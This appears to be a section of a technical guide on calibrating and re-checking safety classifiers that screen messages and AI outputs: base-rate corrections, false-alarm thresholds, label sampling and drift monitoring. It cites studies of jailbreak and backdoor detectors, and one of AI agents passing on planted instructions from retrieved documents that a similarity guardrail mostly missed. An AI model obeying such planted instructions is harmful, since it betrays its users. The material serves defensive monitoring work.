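Suppose a classifier was calibrated on data in which half the messages were harmful, but only 1% of live messages are. If it gives a live message a score of 0.9, the odds that the message is harmful would be 0.9/0.1 = 9 at the old base rate. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 0.091. The true probability is therefore 0.091/1.091, or about 0.083. The table shows the same calculation for other scores and harmful shares.

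| Score on half-harmful data | True probability if 10% of traffic is harmful | If 1% is harmful | If 0.1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If 1% of the messaging company's traffic is harmful, and it wants reviewers to see only messages with a true risk above 0.8, it has to set the threshold at 0.9975 on the uncorrected scores. The cost-based threshold of 1/21 becomes 0.83 on the uncorrected scores. If the company applied 1/21 to the uncorrected scores instead, it would flag every message with a true risk above about 1 in 2,000.

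In this example, the correction adds an intercept of −4.6 to the logit. The company should fix any overconfidence before applying it. If the logits are twice as large as they should be, a score of 0.9 on the half-harmful data corresponds to a probability of 0.75, and the probability in live traffic is 2.9%, not the 8.3% that the correction alone would give.

The company also has to know the live base rate fairly accurately. If 0.5% of messages are harmful instead of 1%, the message that scored 0.9 has a 4.3% risk of being harmful, and if 2% are, the risk is 15.5%.

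The assumption that messages otherwise look the same is often wrong. For instance, the harmless prompts in XSTest are written to resemble harmful ones, while most real messages are about everyday topics such as lunch or meetings and get very low scores. High scores are therefore rarer among harmless live messages than among harmless test items, so the formula overcorrects. It gives a good first estimate of the new scores, but the company still needs labelled live messages to check them.

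The base rate of harmful content can also change which model is best. Hu measured false alarms and misses for six general-purpose models. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and had low accuracy, but if both kinds of error count equally, it was the best of the six when 5% of content or less was harmful, because it raised the fewest false alarms. When 1% of content is harmful, it would misclassify about 10% of items, while flagging nothing would misclassify only 1%. Results at the default threshold of 0.5 on half-harmful data are therefore a poor guide to how any of these models would perform on real traffic.

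### False-alarm limits on new traffic

Setting the threshold by false-alarm rate avoids the base-rate problem, because that rate depends only on harmless messages. But the rate can still shift, because harmless messages also change.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for jailbreak detectors so that 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset would trigger an alert. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, which uses a language model's internal signals, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The calibration sample had only 200 prompts, but they calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to another, though imperfectly.

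Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. With Llama-2, average detection over 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier figure was high partly because the detector was flagging too many prompts. Small changes to the threshold also had large effects. For one type of attack, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

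In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found a similar failure in a text-similarity guardrail, a simple classifier that raises an alert when an AI agent's reply closely resembles the documents it has retrieved. Such a reply may be passing on a planted instruction. For each of two agents, Xiao set a threshold that gave no alerts on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 new legitimate replies, these thresholds flagged 7.8% for one agent and 35.9% for the other. They also missed 18 of the 19 replies that spread an instruction, while the default threshold missed eight.

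The new replies used different request templates and different document formats, so the experiment can't show which change raised the alert rate. Half of them also came from tasks that explicitly asked for copying, which real email would rarely do. The calibration sample was also less informative than its size suggests, because its 192 replies came from only 24 templates. If the replies were independent, seeing no alerts would put the true rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. If every reply to a template got the same result, the sample would be worth 24 observations, and the limit would be about 12%. The small number of templates could therefore explain the 7.8% rate, but not the 35.9%.

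Results for *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), were more reassuring. When the type of text changed, its signal still separated triggered inputs from clean ones, and only the threshold was no longer right. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and setting the threshold on representative traffic from the deployment environment. The results for jailbreak detectors suggest that the team should also measure what the new threshold catches, separately for each type of attack.

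A threshold can fail even on familiar text if the guard applies it more often than in testing. Na's guard can check a reply after every sentence and stop it at the first high score. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply of ten sentences would have a 9.6% chance of being stopped. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring checks usually agree. The company can avoid the problem by recording the highest score that each harmless reply reaches and using those scores to set the threshold.

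### How many labels a 1% false-alarm rate needs

Suppose the company labels a random sample of harmless messages and finds that 1% of them score above the threshold. The table shows how far the true rate could be from 1%.

| Harmless messages labelled | False alarms found | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
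| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 200 messages, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, so one odd message can move it a long way. About 1,000 messages are enough to notice a serious change. If the company acts whenever it finds 16 or more false alarms among 1,000 harmless messages, it will act needlessly about 5% of the time when the true rate is still 1%, and it will catch a doubling of the rate about 84% of the time. Measuring the rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labels.

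When harm is rare, the company can estimate the false alarm rate with far fewer labels by sampling only flagged messages, because it already knows how many messages it flags. Suppose it flags 1,600 of 100,000 messages, and reviewers label a random 300 of those and find 186 harmless, or 62%. That implies about 992 false alarms among roughly 99,000 harmless messages, a rate of 1.0% with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points. A random sample of harmless messages would need about 47,000 labels to be that precise.

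The company can use the same method to find a new threshold. It labels a random sample of its highest-scoring messages, including some below the current threshold, and chooses the score above which the estimated number of harmless messages is 1% of all harmless traffic. But it can't use these labels to estimate how many harmful messages get through with low scores.

### Sampling live traffic

To find that harm, the company has to label messages it didn't flag. A random sample is simplest, but 1,000 messages would contain only about ten harmful ones. It is more efficient to divide the traffic by score, sample each group at a different rate and scale the results back up. Here is an invented week of 100,000 messages, with the same 300 flagged messages as above.

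| Group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 300 | 114 | 608 |
| Just below the cut | 4,000 | 500 | 20 | 160 |
| All other messages | 94,400 | 1,000 | 1 | 94 |

The estimate is 862 harmful messages, of which the classifier caught 608, or 71%. The last row's estimate depends on a single harmful message. Its 95% range runs from about 2 to 525 harmful messages, so the share caught could be from 47% to 79%, even ignoring uncertainty in the other two rows. If the company wants a better estimate of what the classifier misses, it should use most of its extra labels on the low-scoring group.

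The people who label the sample should follow the same written policy as the reviewers and shouldn't see the scores, which could influence their judgment. The sample should also cover different days and many users. A thousand messages from one afternoon may include hundreds about the same event, so, like the replies from Xiao's 24 templates, they would provide much less information than a thousand independent observations.

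### Checking near the cut and in subgroups

In the example, 4% of the messages just below the cut are harmful, with a 95% range of about 2.5% to 6.1%. If their average score is 0.02, the classifier underestimates the risk. With a cost-based threshold of 4.8%, passing these messages may still be right on average, but the margin is small.

An average can also hide a subgroup that needs a different decision. Suppose 400 of the 500 labelled messages are in English and eight of those are harmful, while 100 are in Spanish and 12 of those are harmful. The risk is 2% for English and 12% for Spanish (range about 6% to 20%). The company should flag the Spanish messages in this group, and could correct their scores with a separate intercept once it has more labels. If it tests many subgroups, a few will look bad by chance, so it should confirm any surprise on a fresh sample before acting.

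Useful subgroups include language, topic, type of attack and, for a guard that screens responses, the model that wrote them. Harmless replies to harmful prompts are worth checking separately. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard was 42 points more likely to call the same response unsafe, compared with 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. An assistant that refuses harmful requests would trigger many false alarms from a guard like Qwen3Guard.

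Another useful check is to reword some messages near the threshold and score them again. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards score paraphrases differently, and that small guards are less consistent than large ones. Training them to be consistent also improved their calibration. If rewording often moves a message across the threshold, retraining is better than choosing a new threshold, which won't help much.

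### Refitting the correction

If the odds implied by the scores are off by about the same factor across the whole range, the base rate has probably changed and a new intercept is enough. If high scores are too high and low scores too low, the company should refit the slope as well, using Platt scaling.

The fit has to weight each label by the number of messages it represents. In the invented week, the weight is about 5 for a flagged message, 8 for one just below the cut and 94 for any other. The single harmful message in the last group therefore counts as much as 18 flagged ones and could distort the fit. Combining several weeks of labels reduces this problem if the traffic has been stable.

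After the refit, a cost-based threshold can stay the same, but one based on a false-alarm limit or review capacity has to change whenever the ranking or the traffic changes.

### Checking again after the model changes

The threshold needs a full check after retraining, even if the data and settings are the same. In tests by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA classifiers that differed only in their random seed varied widely in how many harmless prompts they flagged at the same threshold.

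Merging an adapter into the model's weights should change the scores only through rounding error, because the merged matrix is the sum of the two parts. This error can matter if the merged weights are stored at low precision. Merging several adapters into one model is a bigger change, because it produces a classifier that nobody has tested. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, also alters the scores.

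Classifiers that use another model's internal representations as input are particularly fragile. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), simulated changes of only 1% to 2% in those representations made safety classifiers fail, and their confidence scores no longer indicated the errors. The paper recommends retraining the classifier whenever the underlying model is updated.

The company can do much of this checking without new labels. It can score a fixed set of, say, 10,000 recent messages with both the old and the new version. If the old version flags 160 and the new one flags 210, the reviewers' workload will rise by about 30%. To see whether the new decisions are better, people need to label only the messages on which the two versions disagree. The company should run this test on the final version, after any merging and quantization.

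### Deciding in advance when to act

A team that waits to see the results before deciding what counts as a problem will be tempted to explain bad ones away. The messaging company could write down rules like these before release:

- Any change to the weights, precision, prompt or screened model requires a new check before the change goes live.
- If the share of messages flagged in a day leaves the range of the previous two months, someone labels 300 flagged messages within a week.
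- If the estimated false-alarm rate is above 1.5%, and its whole 95% range is above 1%, the company sets a new cut.
- If the harmful share just below the cut is clearly above the cost-based threshold, the company refits the correction and tests it on fresh labels.

The numbers are only examples. Each company has to balance the cost of needless checks against the cost of running with a bad threshold.

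Frequent checks need stricter limits, because each one is another chance of a false trigger. One alternative is to keep a running total of the evidence, as the monitor in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does. Suppose the company wants to know whether its false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Each harmless message that the classifier flags adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69, to the total. Each one it passes subtracts 0.010, and the total never goes below zero. Over 1,000 labelled harmless messages, the total tends to fall by about 3 if the rate is still 1% and to rise by about 4 if it is 2%. Small rises therefore cancel out in normal weeks, while a lasting increase in the rate pushes the total up until it crosses the alarm level. The monitor's developers chose the alarm levels by replaying simulated ordinary traffic and accepting only levels that kept false alarms within a set allowance.

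That simulation has to be large. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) set its alarm level at the 97th percentile of 50 simulated streams, so the level depended almost entirely on the two most extreme streams. The paper also warns that real messages arrive in related bursts, such as long conversations or sudden spikes, which can break the guarantees of methods that assume the order of messages doesn't matter. The company can allow for this by replaying whole days of its own past traffic instead of shuffled messages.
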